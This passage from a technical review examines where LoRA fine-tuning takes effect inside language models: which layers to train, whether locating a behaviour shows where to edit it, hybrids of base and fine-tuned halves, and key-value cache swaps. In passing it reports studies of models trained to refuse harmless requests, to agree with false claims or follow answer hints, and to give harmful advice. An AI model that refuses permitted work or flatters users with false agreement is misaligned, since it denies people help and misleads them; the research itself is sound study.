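Chopra also used a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites each hidden state as a combination of a few features from a large dictionary. On logical inference, the similarity between the feature values before and after fine-tuning was 0.87 at layer 7 and 0.56 at layer 22. Some of this drop may arise because the autoencoder was built for the original model and fits the fine-tuned one poorly, as a base-model lens might.

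Safety training changed layer 22 more than layer 7 by both similarity measures. Chopra's counts of strongly affected features for safety training reverse the usual pattern, with 30 at layer 7 and only 10 at layer 22. But the procedure keeps ten features for each direction it flags as unusual, so the counts show only that it flagged three directions at layer 7 and one at layer 22.

### Training the top, the bottom or a selection

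Earlier work suggested that training only the layers nearest the output is often enough. Lee, Tang and Lin (2019), in *What Would Elsa Do?*, froze the lower layers of BERT and of RoBERTa, a closely related model, and trained the rest. On most tasks, training 3 to 5 of 12 layers, or 6 to 7 of 24, was enough to reach 90% of the quality achieved by training every layer. BERT-base scored 84.2% on MultiNLI with every layer trained, 82.0% with only the top three trained, and 56.4% with only the output layer trained. The exception was CoLA, a test of whether sentences are grammatical, where training only the top three layers lowered the score from 58.3 to 47.5.

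Lee and colleagues always froze layers starting from the bottom, so their results show that the top layers can learn most of these tasks, but don't show that other layers would do worse. In Chen and colleagues' experiment, training LoRA in only the bottom 20 of 32 layers worked nearly as well as training it in all of them, so training different parts of a model can evidently be enough.

In *Higher Layers Need More LoRA Experts*, Gao, Chen and colleagues (2024) trained every layer but gave some layers more capacity. Each layer had several pairs of LoRA matrices, called experts, and a small router that chose two experts for each token. In the 32-layer LLaMA-2 7B, they compared two allocations, one rising from 2 experts per layer in the lowest quarter of the layers to 8 in the highest, and the other falling from 8 to 2.

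The top-heavy version scored 79.0% on CommonsenseQA, compared with 77.2% for the bottom-heavy one. The test has 1,221 questions, so each score has a standard error of about 1.2 points. On MRPC, a test of recognising paraphrases, the bottom-heavy version scored higher, at 84.6% to 83.5%. When Gao and colleagues first trained the models on general instructions, the top-heavy version scored higher on MRPC as well, but lower on OpenbookQA, at 78.4% to 78.8%. Overall, the results favour the upper layers only slightly.

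They attribute the advantage to redundancy among experts in the lower layers, where the distance between their weight matrices is smaller. But the distance could be smaller simply because training changes the lower layers less, which gives the experts there less opportunity to move apart. *AlphaLoRA* (2024) later replaced the fixed pattern with an allocation based on a measure of each layer's quality.

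More recent methods choose the layers before training begins. *Aletheia* (2026) uses a quick gradient test. Zuo, Huang and Wang (2026), in *Mechanistic Insights into LoRA*, instead set the output of one attention or feed-forward part of the frozen base model to zero and record how much the probability of the model's most likely next token changes. They then train LoRA only in the layers with the largest effects.

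In Qwen2.5-1.5B, training 8 of 28 layers this way averaged 59.1% on eight commonsense tests, compared with 56.9% for LoRA of the same rank in all layers. With a higher rank, it averaged 47.8% on three mathematics tests, compared with 45.5% for LoRA in all layers. Training a selected half of the layers also beat LoRA in all layers on each of eight models, by 0.2 to 1.9 points.

The layers identified as most important depended on the dataset. Zuo and colleagues fine-tuned the 24-layer Qwen2.5-0.5B on four datasets and listed the seven most important layers for each. When they compared the lists in pairs, an average of only 39.5% of the layers on either list were on both. Only the bottom three layers were on all four lists.

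They take this ranking to show where LoRA takes effect, but setting a part's output to zero also removes what the base model does there. The bottom layers may rank highly just because the model can't work without them, as Lad and colleagues found when they deleted the first layer. Even if so, the scores after selective training show that the ranking is useful for choosing which layers to train.

### Does locating a behaviour show where to change it?

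Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, tested a natural assumption, that the best place to change a fact is where the model stores it. They located facts with causal tracing, a form of activation patching. Given a prompt about the city where the Space Needle stands, GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters, assigns "Seattle" a probability of 0.92. Adding random noise to the tokens of the name reduces this to 0.001. The experimenter then restores some of the original values at one position, in a few neighbouring layers, and measures the recovery:

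tracing effect = p(Seattle | noisy name, restored values) − p(Seattle | noisy name)

A large effect means the restored values carry information about the answer. Hase and colleagues restored the outputs of the feed-forward parts because earlier work had linked these to factual knowledge.

They then used ROME, a method that rewrites a fact by altering one feed-forward matrix, to teach the model a false answer. They measured success by how much of the possible increase in probability the edit achieved:

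rewrite score = (p_after − p_before) / (1 − p_before)

where p is the probability of the false answer. If tracing found the best place to edit, layers with a large tracing effect should also have had high rewrite scores. Across 652 facts, the tracing effect explained 1.6% of the variance in the rewrite score, and the choice of layer explained 94.7%. Adding the tracing effect to the choice of layer raised the figure only to 94.8%.

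Part of this contrast comes from how well ROME works. Its average rewrite score was above 96% at every layer Hase and colleagues tested except the last, so there was little variation for tracing to predict. But they also tried three other editing methods and other goals, such as erasing or reinforcing a fact. In these experiments, the choice of layer explained 58.5% of the variance on average, and tracing never added more than 3.2 points.

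They suggest that many layers can store a given fact, so an edit in one layer can override what other layers contribute. They admit this is puzzling, because swapping layers at random badly damages a model. They tested only short factual prompts and models with at most 6 billion parameters, so the result may not hold for a skill such as translation.

Later work supports and extends this warning. *Golden Layers and Where to Find Them* (Datta, Liu and Chhabra, 2026) found that editing a single well-chosen layer usually works almost as well as choosing the best layer for each fact. In LLaMA2-7B, editing one fixed layer gave a rewrite accuracy of 0.9995 on a standard dataset of false facts, compared with 1.0 when the layer was chosen for each fact. The gap was larger on longer texts about people, where editing one fixed layer of Gemma3-12B scored 0.85 and choosing the best layer each time scored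 0.93. The layers that worked well were in different parts of the three models tested.

Datta and colleagues also propose a way to find such layers without trying each one. For every layer, they take the dot product of the gradients for the old and new answers. This method usually chose better layers than causal tracing, although in GPT-2 XL it improved the overall score by only about 2% on average.

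In *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, Wang and Veitch (2025) searched for the best possible edit at a given location and found that edits at random locations could work as well as training the full model. A successful edit is therefore little evidence that the behaviour is located where the edit was made. Consistent with this, Sehanobish and Lovering's adapter with randomly chosen entries nearly matched full LoRA in supervised fine-tuning.

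Despite both findings, training near the layer where a behaviour has been located could still have some other benefit, such as fewer side effects. *Human Interventions as Labels* (Zavattari, Tommasi and Prencipe, 2026) tested this with models that ask needless questions. For example, a user asks for the draft addressed to Sam, and the model asks which draft the user means, even though there is only one. In each of five models, shifting the hidden state along one direction at one layer stopped 72% to 100% of these questions.

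Zavattari and colleagues then trained two LoRA adapters per model on the same corrections, one in a band of layers chosen from these results and one in all layers. To pass, an adapter had to at least halve the number of times a simulated supervisor stepped in, while preserving the model's general abilities and its clarifying questions about requests that really were ambiguous. The table shows how many training runs passed.

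| Model | Depth of the located layer | LoRA in the chosen band | LoRA in all layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 78% | 3 of 3 | 0 of 3 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 81% | 0 of 1 | 1 of 1 |
| OLMo-3-7B | 66% | 0 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| Mistral-Nemo-12B | 55% | 0 of 3 | 2 of 3 |
| Phi-4 | 55% | 1 of 3 | 3 of 3 |

Local training was clearly better in one model and worse in the other four. Zavattari and colleagues wrote down two rules for predicting the outcome, one based on hidden-state geometry and one on depth, but both failed on new models.

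Another experiment on Gemma suggests that the number of layers matters as well as their position. With LoRA in three layers, the model couldn't learn the corrections. With 8 to 12 layers, it learned never to ask any questions. It learned to skip the needless questions and keep the useful ones only with LoRA in 18 of its 26 layers. Qwen2.5-3B learned to do this with LoRA in 8 of its 36 layers.

### Why the studies favour different layers

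| Study | Measurement | Favoured layers |
|---|---|---|
| Zhao and colleagues | Change in weights and hidden states | Near the output |
| Zhao and colleagues | Score after training selected blocks | Between about 20% and 80% of the depth |
| Billa | Change in hidden states | Near the output |
| Chopra | Change in hidden states | Layer 22, compared with layers 7 and 13 |
| Lee and colleagues | Score after freezing the lower layers | The last quarter or slightly more is enough on most tasks |
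| Gao and colleagues | Score with more LoRA matrices in some layers | Upper layers, by a small margin |
| Zuo and colleagues | Score after training selected layers | Different layers for different tasks |
| Datta and colleagues | Success of factual edits | A fixed layer that differs between models |
| Zavattari and colleagues | Score after training near a located behaviour | All layers in four models, the chosen band in one |

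Training only the top layers worked for Lee and colleagues but not for Zhao and colleagues, and differences in the output layer may be part of the reason. BERT needs a new output layer for classification tasks, and the layers just below it have to produce hidden states that it can use. A chat model that answers GSM8K problems keeps its old unembedding, so its top layers may need less adjustment.

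As in Chen and colleagues' removal experiment, the effect of which layers are trained is hard to separate from the effect of how strongly the model is fine-tuned. At the same rank and learning rate, adapters in all layers can change the model more than adapters in eight. A fair comparison would tune the learning rate separately for each set of layers and include random sets of the same size.

The ranking also depends on what counts as success. In Qwen2.5-3B, the two adapters reduced the simulated supervisor's workload by similar amounts, 84% to 86% for the local adapter and 78% to 86% for the full adapter. The full adapter failed because it also suppressed 11 to 14 of about 100 justified questions, exceeding the limit of 10.

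## Do the fine-tuned upper layers work without the fine-tuned lower ones?

Chen and colleagues removed LoRA above a boundary, which left base upper layers on top of fine-tuned lower ones. Their test measures how much the upper layers' fine-tuning adds when the lower layers are also fine-tuned. The reverse combination, fine-tuned upper layers on top of base lower ones, would show what the upper layers' fine-tuning can do alone. The result depends on the training. In five instruction-tuned models, the upper layers' fine-tuning kept on average about a third of its usual effect when the lower layers were base layers, but in a model fine-tuned on mathematics it kept its full effect.

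### Four ways to combine two halves

A fine-tuned model has the same layers as its base model, with different weights. One can therefore cut both models at the same layer and join either lower part to either upper part. Two of the four combinations are the original models, and two are hybrids:

| | Base upper layers | Fine-tuned upper layers |
|---|---|---|
| Base lower layers | Y(B,B): the base model | Y(B,D): the reverse hybrid |
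| Fine-tuned lower layers | Y(D,B): LoRA removed above the boundary | Y(D,D): the fine-tuned model |

Y stands for any quantity measured at the output. The first letter in brackets is the model that supplies the lower layers, and the second is the model that supplies the upper layers. B is the base model, and D (for "descendant") is the fine-tuned model.

Zhou (2026), in *Same Targets, Different Computation*, ran all four combinations on the same text and compared the logits of two tokens. The base and fine-tuned models start from the same prompt and repeatedly choose their most probable next token, producing the same text until their choices first differ. At that position, Y is the logit of the fine-tuned model's choice minus the logit of the base model's choice. If Y is 2, the fine-tuned model's choice is e², or about 7.4, times as probable as the base model's.

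The upper layers' fine-tuning has one effect after base lower layers and another after fine-tuned lower layers:

Δ_B = Y(B,D) − Y(B,B)

Δ_D = Y(D,D) − Y(D,B)

The difference between the two effects is

C = Δ_D − Δ_B

If C is zero, the upper layers' fine-tuning has the same effect whether or not the lower layers are fine-tuned. A positive C means it has more effect when they are. A negative C means it has less, as would happen if the lower layers' fine-tuning had already produced part of that effect.

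Written out, C = Y(D,D) − Y(D,B) − Y(B,D) + Y(B,B). Swapping the lower and upper layers in this formula doesn't change C. C therefore measures how strongly the two halves of the fine-tuning depend on each other, but it can't show that the dependence runs in only one direction.

### What removing LoRA leaves untested

Comparing a full adapter with one that has lost its upper LoRA matrices gives Δ_D and nothing else. An invented example shows how much this can hide. Suppose two fine-tuned models, P and Q, have these accuracies:

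| Lower layers | Upper layers | Model P | Model Q |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base | Base | 40% | 40% |
| Fine-tuned | Base | 69% | 69% |
| Base | Fine-tuned | 68% | 41% |
| Fine-tuned | Fine-tuned | 70% | 70% |

When the lower layers are fine-tuned, removing the upper layers' fine-tuning lowers the score by only one point in both models (Δ_D = 1). Without the fine-tuned lower layers, the fine-tuned upper layers add 28 points in P but only one in Q (Δ_B), so C is −27 in P and zero in Q. Either fine-tuned half is therefore enough in P, while in Q the adaptation depends on the lower layers.

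Chen and colleagues conclude that the lower LoRA matrices are essential. But they would get the same scores from P, where that conclusion is wrong, and Q, where it is right. To distinguish P from Q, they would have to remove the LoRA matrices below the boundary while keeping those above it, and also report the base model's score.

The household-game adapter in *From LoRA to Language* comes closer to this test, since the model still won about half of its games with LoRA only in the upper band of layers. But Δ_B depends on how many games the base model would win without any adapter.

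### How much of the effect survives on base lower layers?

Zhou compared five base models with their instruction-tuned versions: Llama-3.1 8B, Qwen3 4B, Mistral 7B, OLMo-2 7B and Qwen2.5 32B. Zhou split each model at about 60% of its depth and used 600 prompts covering conversation, formatting instructions and safety. On average, the fine-tuned upper layers added 0.76 logits when placed after base lower layers and 2.44 after fine-tuned ones. These gains multiplied the odds of the fine-tuned model's choice over the other token by about 2 and more than 11, respectively. C was positive in all five pairs, ranging from 1.25 in Llama to 2.53 in Mistral.

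The fine-tuned upper layers still changed the output when placed on top of base lower layers, but less reliably in the expected direction. Replacing base upper layers with fine-tuned ones changed the top-ranked token in 49% of cases with base lower layers and in 53% with fine-tuned lower layers. The fine-tuned model's choice rose to first place in 22% of cases with base lower layers, compared with 51% with fine-tuned ones. The hybrid with base lower layers therefore switched to some other token in roughly a quarter of all cases.

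The dependence also extends beyond a single token. For four fine-tuned versions of Llama, Zhou inserted the fine-tuned model's choice and scored short fixed continuations from both original models. Adding eight more tokens raised C from 1.17 to 2.71 on the same cases. When Zhou shuffled the continuations, C was only 0.87, so most of the increase seems to depend on the text making sense. These results don't show what a hybrid would write if it generated the text itself.

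The five averages hide large differences between kinds of training. Zhou also compared seven fine-tuned versions of the same Llama-3.1-8B base model on 1,400 mixed prompts:

| Fine-tuned version | Main training | C (logits) |
|---|---|---|
| OpenMath2 | Mathematics | −0.54 |
| Tulu, first stage | Imitating example replies | 0.46 |
| R1-Distill | Long written reasoning from DeepSeek's R1 | 1.39 |
| Meta's Instruct version | General assistant training | 1.57 |
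| Hermes 3 | General assistant training | 1.65 |
| Tulu, second stage | Learning from preferred replies | 1.73 |
| Tulu, final version | All stages | 2.20 |

The three Tulu models are successive checkpoints from one training process, and C grows at each stage. OpenMath2's upper layers, by contrast, don't depend on the fine-tuned lower layers. On mathematics prompts, the upper layers add 3.43 logits after base lower layers and 3.28 after fine-tuned ones. The base model's lower layers evidently already produce hidden states that the fine-tuned upper layers can use.

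The upper layers' fine-tuning can matter even when C is near zero. In OpenMath2, it shifts the contest by more than three logits whether the lower half is base or fine-tuned, so removing it would undo a large part of the change at these tokens.

Zhou also trained two LoRA adapters on plain text, one on computer code and one on biomedical writing. Each improved the model's predictions of new text of the same kind by almost 5%. On the mixed prompts, C was −0.002 for the code adapter and 0.018 for the biomedical one. On prompts from their own fields, C was 0.03 for the code adapter and 0.28 for the biomedical one. This shows that further training doesn't automatically create the dependence found in instruction-tuned models. It is weaker evidence than the OpenMath2 result because C would also be near zero if the training had barely changed the upper layers' effect on these tokens.

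### The same answers, learned in different ways

The released models differ in training data, training method and amount of training, so any of these could explain why C differs between them. Zhou therefore ran a controlled experiment. Each example contained a short problem and an answer in one of four forms: plain text, a JSON object, an XML field, or the answer spelled backwards. Two sets of training data had identical target answers, but one specified the form with an ordinary instruction and the other with an invented code word such as "DAX".

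For both Qwen3-4B and Llama-3.1-8B, Zhou trained three LoRA adapters on each set, with 1,928 examples per adapter. All of them learned the task, and at least 99.8% of their outputs had the requested form. The two sets nevertheless produced very different values of C:

| Base model | Run | C, familiar instructions | C, new codes | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 1 | 0.83 | 3.88 | 3.05 |
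| Qwen3-4B | 2 | 0.37 | 9.87 | 9.50 |
| Qwen3-4B | 3 | 1.58 | 5.71 | 4.13 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1 | −4.55 | −2.45 | 2.09 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 2 | −6.22 | −2.50 | 3.72 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 3 | −3.82 | 2.91 | 6.73 |

The codes raised C in all six comparisons, by an average of 5.56 logits in Qwen3-4B and 4.18 in Llama-3.1-8B. But the size of the increase varied more than fourfold between runs.

The size also depends on which token the target is compared with. Zhou first used the base model's most probable alternative under each prompt. These alternatives differed between the familiar instructions and the codes in nearly every case, so Zhou switched to one shared alternative before combining the results. Using the target token's logit alone, the increase was 4.13 in Llama but only 2.15 in Qwen, where the 95% interval ran from 0.06 to 5.05. The direction of the result is therefore more certain than its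 size, especially for Qwen.

Zhou suggests a plausible reason for the increase. A base model can already recognise a request for JSON, so fine-tuned upper layers can act on hidden states much like the ones it normally produces. But it has never learned that "DAX" is a request for JSON, so some layers have to learn this link during fine-tuning. If lower layers learn it, the upper layers need what those layers add to the hidden state.

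This explanation remains a hypothesis, because the experiment measures the dependence but doesn't identify its mechanism. The experiment does show that the target answers don't determine how an adapter divides the work between lower and upper layers. Two adapters can learn to give the same answers about equally reliably, even though the upper half of one works with the base model's lower layers and the upper half of the other depends much more on its own lower half.

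In the Llama runs with familiar instructions, C was strongly negative, so the upper layers' fine-tuning helped the target token more when the lower layers came from the base model than when they were also fine-tuned. We would expect this if both halves had learned to do some of the same work, as in the invented model P. With the codes, C was still negative in two of the three runs. In those two runs, the codes reduced the overlap between the halves but did not make each half depend on the other.

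### Moving part of a behaviour

Zhou's main comparisons concern individual tokens in fixed texts. Experiments that score answers to whole questions also show that part of a fine-tuning change can have a different effect without the rest.

Gupta, Zhang and Jin (2026), in *Consistency Training Suppresses Cue Following Without Teaching Cue Selectivity*, studied models that change their answers after a hint such as "I believe the answer is B". They trained Gemma-2-2B-it and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to resist such hints, using four methods. To locate the learned resistance, they divided the layers into four blocks and copied the trained attention weights into the original model one block at a time. They already knew that a group of attention heads in the middle layers carries the hint to the answer. Two of the blocks were below these heads and one was above.

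With the methods that align hidden states or attention patterns, fine-tuned upper layers could do very little on top of original lower ones. The block above the heads reproduced at most 8% of the corrected answers, while either lower block alone reproduced 49% to 73%. But in Llama trained on target answers instead, the upper block reproduced a quarter of the corrections.

The blocks' shares can't be added, because two lower blocks that each reproduce 60% of the corrections would total 120%. The blocks probably do some of the same work, so we can't infer from the upper block's small effect by itself what would happen if it were removed from the trained model.

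*Many Biases, One Circuit* (2026), by the same researchers, swapped attention patterns between checkpoints. An attention pattern is how strongly each position draws on the others. Swapping the patterns of the middle layers transferred 61% to 73% of the difference in behaviour in two model families. Swapping the patterns of only the three layers that read the hint transferred about half of the difference in OLMo, but in Tulu it moved the model's behaviour away from that of the checkpoint that supplied the patterns. Transferring only part of the change can evidently move behaviour in the wrong direction when the surrounding layers don't match.

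### Why can the upper LoRA matrices be dropped at so little cost?

Chen and colleagues' models kept or improved most of their scores without the upper LoRA matrices, so their Δ_D was close to zero on most tasks. In Zhou's five instruction-tuned models, Δ_D averaged 2.44 logits. The location of the cut doesn't explain the difference, because Zhou cut at about 60% of the depth, and Chen and colleagues' best boundaries for Llama-3.1-8B, layers 15 to 20 of 32, are at 47% to 63%. C also varies little in Zhou's models when the cut moves from 40% of the depth (average 1.67) to 50% (1.80) or 60% (1.69), but it falls to 0.84 at 90% and to 0.34 when the upper part is only the last layer.

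The choice of tokens matters more. Zhou measured each effect at a position where the base and fine-tuned models disagree, which is where fine-tuning is most likely to make a difference. The first disagreement is also unusually sensitive, since C was only 56% as large at a randomly chosen later one. A summary or written solution also contains many tokens on which both models agree, and removing LoRA may change nothing at those tokens.

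A large effect on the next token can also have only a small effect on accuracy. On GSM8K, Zhou took a position where the base and fine-tuned models chose different tokens, inserted one of the two, and let the fine-tuned model finish the solution. Meta's Instruct version solved 74.9% of the problems after its own token and 71.7% after the base model's. The final Tulu model solved 80.9% and 78.4%. The fine-tuned models evidently recover from the base model's choice in most solutions. Removing LoRA can affect every token rather than one, so these small losses don't predict how much it would reduce accuracy.

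Accuracy can even conceal a contribution completely. In another invented example, suppose that the correct token trails its only rival by 2 logits in the base model, leads by 1 in both hybrids, and leads by 4 in the fine-tuned model:

| Combination | Lead (logits) | Probability | Correct token ranks first? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | −2 | 0.12 | No |
| Either hybrid | 1 | 0.73 | Yes |
| Fine-tuned model | 4 | 0.98 | Yes |

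Fine-tuning the upper layers adds 3 logits whether the lower layers are base or fine-tuned, so C is zero. In probabilities, it adds 0.61 with base lower layers and 0.25 with fine-tuned ones, so C is −0.36. If we only count correct answers, removing it from the fine-tuned model doesn't reduce the number correct. The same model can therefore support Chen and colleagues' result when we look at scores, even though its upper layers contribute a great deal in logits.

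The breadth of training probably matters too. Zhou's five pairs compare models with no instruction training to finished assistants trained on many kinds of request. Chen and colleagues trained each adapter on a single task, mostly in chat models whose upper layers could already follow instructions. The low values of C for OpenMath2 and for the adapters trained on code and biomedical text also suggest that narrow training creates less dependence between the halves.

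But narrow training doesn't guarantee this. Zhou's code-word adapters learned a very narrow task, yet in Qwen3-4B their two halves depended strongly on each other. What the base model has already learned may matter as much as the number of tasks. Chen and colleagues used familiar tasks, such as summarising a chat and translating the news. Removing the upper LoRA matrices from an adapter that had learned new codes would be a harder test of their method.

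Reasoning may be another difficult case. *Rank-1 LoRAs Encode Interpretable Reasoning Signals* (2025) takes an adapter that teaches a model to reason and switches it off in one layer at a time. The output distribution generally changed most when the adapter was missing from middle-to-upper layers, especially 44, 45, 46 and 62. This measure favours layers near the output and doesn't show whether the answers got worse. But removing the adapter from all feed-forward parts did lower the scores severely, and on one of three tasks the model scored below the base model, which has no adapter.

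Small changes in scores are also poor evidence that the upper and lower halves are independent. Zhao and colleagues attributed the small losses from swapping the top layers to stronger coupling between neighbouring layers near the top, but their swaps changed MMLU accuracy too little to test this explanation. The four-way comparison on tokens that fine-tuning changes would be a better test.

### Do hybrid models produce unnatural hidden states?

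The two halves of any hybrid were never trained together, as is also true of a model that has lost its upper LoRA matrices. The upper layers may therefore receive hidden states outside the normal range, and the output may reflect this mismatch more than what either half contributes.

*Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) describes how this can mislead. A model may contain "hidden pathways", meaning units, directions or circuits that are inactive on natural hidden states but become active when an experimenter inserts an unusual one. An experiment could then succeed through a pathway that plays no part in the model's normal behaviour. An unusual state can also be harmless, for example if it differs only in ways that do not affect the later layers.

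Researchers disagree about how often the harmful kind occurs. *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* (2026), which tests ways to detect misleading interventions, reports that one group made activation patching succeed through a dormant pathway and that another questioned how common such cases are in practice. It also cites evidence that patching results include interaction effects, which grow as the inserted state moves further from the original one. C is itself an interaction, so its rise from one Tulu stage to the next could partly reflect hidden states that have moved further from the base model's.

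When the score is accuracy, damage from mixing the models inflates C. C is the two original models' total score minus the two hybrids' total, so if mixing lowers each hybrid's accuracy by 5 points, C rises by 10 even if the two halves of the fine-tuning are independent. When the score compares two tokens, as Zhou's does, general damage doesn't necessarily favour either token, so it could raise or lower C.

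Zhou's checks address several ways this could happen. The software recomputed the entire text for every hybrid, so the upper layers didn't reuse stored results from another model. Joining each original model's own two halves reproduced its normal logits exactly. All four combinations used the same final normalisation and unembedding, and the average C over the five pairs was 1.68 with the fine-tuned model's version of these and 1.70 with the base model's.

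Zhou also tested whether both models represent the same information in rotated form, by fitting a rotation to align their hidden states. On separate examples, C barely changed, from 1.61 to 1.62, so a rotation doesn't seem to explain the result. Size alone doesn't explain it either, because a control that preserved the size of a change but scrambled its entries and signs produced only 0.31 times the effect. The shared text doesn't matter much, since C was still about 1.5 whether the base or the instruction-tuned models had written the text themselves.

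The same procedure gave OpenMath2's hybrids a C close to zero on mathematics prompts, so joining layers from different checkpoints doesn't always produce a positive C. Together, these results make it unlikely that a general mismatch explains the whole effect. They can't rule out a hidden pathway, so Zhou limits the claim to how an upper-layer change uses the hidden states below it when the model predicts the next token.

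Complete hybrids can work surprisingly well. *Rethinking the Multilingual Reasoning Gap with Layer Swap* (2026) built them by copying ten consecutive layers from an English-trained version of Qwen3-8B into a French-trained one, and scored the result on five French benchmarks. In *Represented but misread*, Laubrock (2026) joined base and fine-tuned checkpoints of Apertus and OLMo 2 at many depths, and every hybrid produced fluent text.

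A hybrid can write fluently and still make judgements outside the range of its two originals. In telling human from AI writing, 10 of 36 hybrids fell reliably outside that range, compared with only 1 of 28 in telling true statements from false ones. So joining the checkpoints doesn't disturb every judgement. But the original models were good at telling true from false and close to chance at telling human from AI writing, where small disturbances can easily reorder the texts. Laubrock points out that a fair control would be another near-chance judgement that fine-tuning had left unchanged.

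Compatibility can also change quickly during training. In *Collapse, Repair, and Drift*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned three speech recognition models on Chinese dialects and tested both kinds of hybrid at successive depths, using checkpoints from the first few updates. With some learning rates, the models' error rates rose sharply at the start and then recovered. Around the peak, pretrained and fine-tuned layers worked badly together, and the depth of the worst mismatch varied between models and between checkpoints. By the tenth update, the mismatch was generally smaller and more even across depth. A hybrid built from an early checkpoint can therefore fail at a particular boundary because of a temporary disruption, even if the layers on either side have no lasting difference in function.

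## At which tokens does fine-tuning take effect?

When a model is split at one layer, its fine-tuned part still runs on every token, in both the prompt and the answer. Comparing layers therefore can't show whether fine-tuning changed how the model processes the question or how it produces the answer. To separate the two, researchers switch fine-tuning on for some tokens and off for others. An adapter that makes a model answer in German acts mostly on the prompt. One that teaches a new data format acts mainly while the model writes the answer, and one that teaches a new fact can act at either stage.

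### What a curve at the answer position leaves out

In a prompt of 200 tokens, a fine-tuned model applies its altered layers at all 200 positions. The layer-by-layer probability curve for the first answer token uses only the hidden states at the last position. Changes from fine-tuning at the other 199 positions can affect the answer only through attention.

Each attention part computes three vectors for every position: a query q, a key k and a value v. Leaving aside the division into attention heads, the weight that position t gives to position s is

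a_ts = e^(q_t · k_s / √d) / Σ_r e^(q_t · k_r / √d)

where d is the length of a key and the sum runs over all positions r up to t. Position t then receives the weighted sum of the values, Σ_s a_ts v_s. A token's key affects how strongly later positions draw on it, and its value determines what they get.

A token's keys and values depend only on that token and earlier ones, so they stay the same as the text grows. The software computes them once per layer and stores them in the key-value cache. In *Shared-Prefix KV Reuse Across Standard LoRA Adapters*, Rajput (2026) measured a cache of 940 megabytes for the small model Qwen3-1.7B with a prompt of 8,192 tokens.

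In a standard transformer, information passes from earlier positions to later ones within the network only through the key-value cache. A fine-tuned model can therefore differ from its base model both in the cache it builds from the prompt and in the weights it applies from the end of the prompt onwards. A curve at the answer position shows the combined effect of these differences.

### Exchanging the cache between two models

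In *KV-Cache Patching*, Loos and Eberle (2026) separated fine-tuning's effect on the cache from its effect on how the model answers from that cache. They trained LoRA adapters for 12 tasks on each of three chat models, Qwen2.5-7B, Qwen3.5-4B and Llama-3.1-8B. They then had each base model answer using its fine-tuned version's cache, and vice versa.

We can describe the exchange with the LoRA switch used earlier for layers, now with an index t for the token:

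W + g_t · BA

Giving the base model the fine-tuned model's cache for every prompt token except the last has the same effect as setting g_t to 1 for those tokens and to 0 from the last prompt token onwards. The last prompt token must be handled separately because the model predicts the first answer token at that position. Loos and Eberle therefore tested three versions, swapping the cache for all prompt tokens except the last, for the whole prompt, or for the whole text, including the answer as it was generated.

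| Trained behaviour | Base model with the fine-tuned cache | Fine-tuned model with the base cache |
|---|---|---|
| Answering in German; refusing harmless requests | Mostly appears | Mostly disappears |
| Writing without capital letters | Appears, but in only about 48% of answers from Qwen2.5 | Disappears, but only partly in Qwen2.5 |
| Reasoning step by step despite an instruction not to | Appears | Disappears in the Qwen models, persists in Llama |
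| Giving harmful answers; agreeing with false claims | Partly appears, mostly once the cache includes the last prompt token | Mostly disappears; agreement with false claims depends on how much of the cache changes |
| Extracting JSON records; semantic parsing | Does not appear | Mostly persists if only the prompt's cache changes |
| Transcribing Georgian or Hungarian words into phonetic symbols | Partly appears | Mostly persists |

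The harmful answers came from models trained on bad medical advice, risky financial advice or extreme sports and tested on other subjects. Qwen2.5 fine-tuned on the medical advice gave harmful answers 7.2% of the time. The base model never did so with its own cache, but did 4.8% of the time when it used the fine-tuned model's cache for the whole text.

The split probably depends on what the base model can already do. All three models can write German, and an explicit instruction would have produced the behavior in any of the first three rows without training. The fine-tuned cache seems to act much like such an instruction. In the JSON task, the model had to use field names, unit conversions and codes that appeared only in the training data. For semantic parsing, which turns a sentence into a tree of labels, the model had to learn 117 labels for intents and 77 for details. The fine-tuned cache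 is of little help to a base model that hasn't learned these labels.

The scoring may exaggerate the contrast. A JSON record counted as correct only if every field matched, while a German answer only had to be recognisably German. A cache that helped the base model get half the fields right in each record would therefore have scored zero. The result also covers only what ordinary fine-tuning puts into the cache, which may be less than a cache can hold. Loos and Eberle cite work in which caches trained for the purpose matched fine-tuning on reasoning tasks.

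### A few fixed tokens carry much of the effect

To find out which prompt tokens matter, Loos and Eberle extended the exchange one token at a time and compared the resulting predictions with those of both original models. If D_B is the average KL divergence from the base model's predictions and D_F the average divergence from the fine-tuned model's, the score is

s = D_B / (D_B + D_F)

It is 0 when the predictions match the base model and 1 when they match the fine-tuned one.

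In Qwen2.5, the score for several behaviours rose quickly within the system prompt, the text that precedes the user's message. It rose most at the word "Qwen", the comma after it and some tokens of the chat template, which marks where each speaker's turn begins and ends. The user's words added little. The template tokens just before the answer added another shift, which was largest for harmful answers and agreement with false claims. Qwen3.5 had no system prompt in this experiment, and almost all of its shift for conventions and dispositions came from the last few template tokens.

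All these tokens were identical in every training example. Loos and Eberle suggest that fine-tuning can store a behaviour at positions that are always present, where every answer token can retrieve it. The score is only a proxy, because divergences of 30 and 10, where the predictions resemble neither model, give the same 0.75 as divergences of 3 and 1.

The training prompt can also affect which tokens a habit depends on, even when the layers are similar. Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Persona Hierarchy Model*, fine-tuned models to mention goblins, using a different system prompt for each model. They then replaced each fine-tuned model's hidden states with the base model's, at one layer and one group of tokens at a time. Doing this in the middle layers reduced the habit most. In a model trained with "You are a helpful assistant", the habit spread to other system prompts and depended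 mainly on the template tokens that introduce the reply. In models where the habit stayed tied to the training prompt, it depended mainly on the tokens before the user's message.

### The learning rate can move a behaviour

The learning rate sets how far each training step changes the weights. For German answers in Qwen2.5, it strongly affected whether the fine-tuned model still needed its own cache. The table shows the percentage of German answers when Loos and Eberle swapped the cache of every prompt token except the last.

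| Training | Learning rate | Fine-tuned model with the base cache | Base model with the fine-tuned cache |
|---|---|---|---|
| LoRA | 0.00001 | about 0 | 78–97 |
| LoRA | 0.0001 | 64 | 78–97 |
| LoRA | 0.0002 | 86 | 78–97 |
| All weights | 0.00002 | 92 | 72 |
| All weights | 0.00003 | 97 | 21 |

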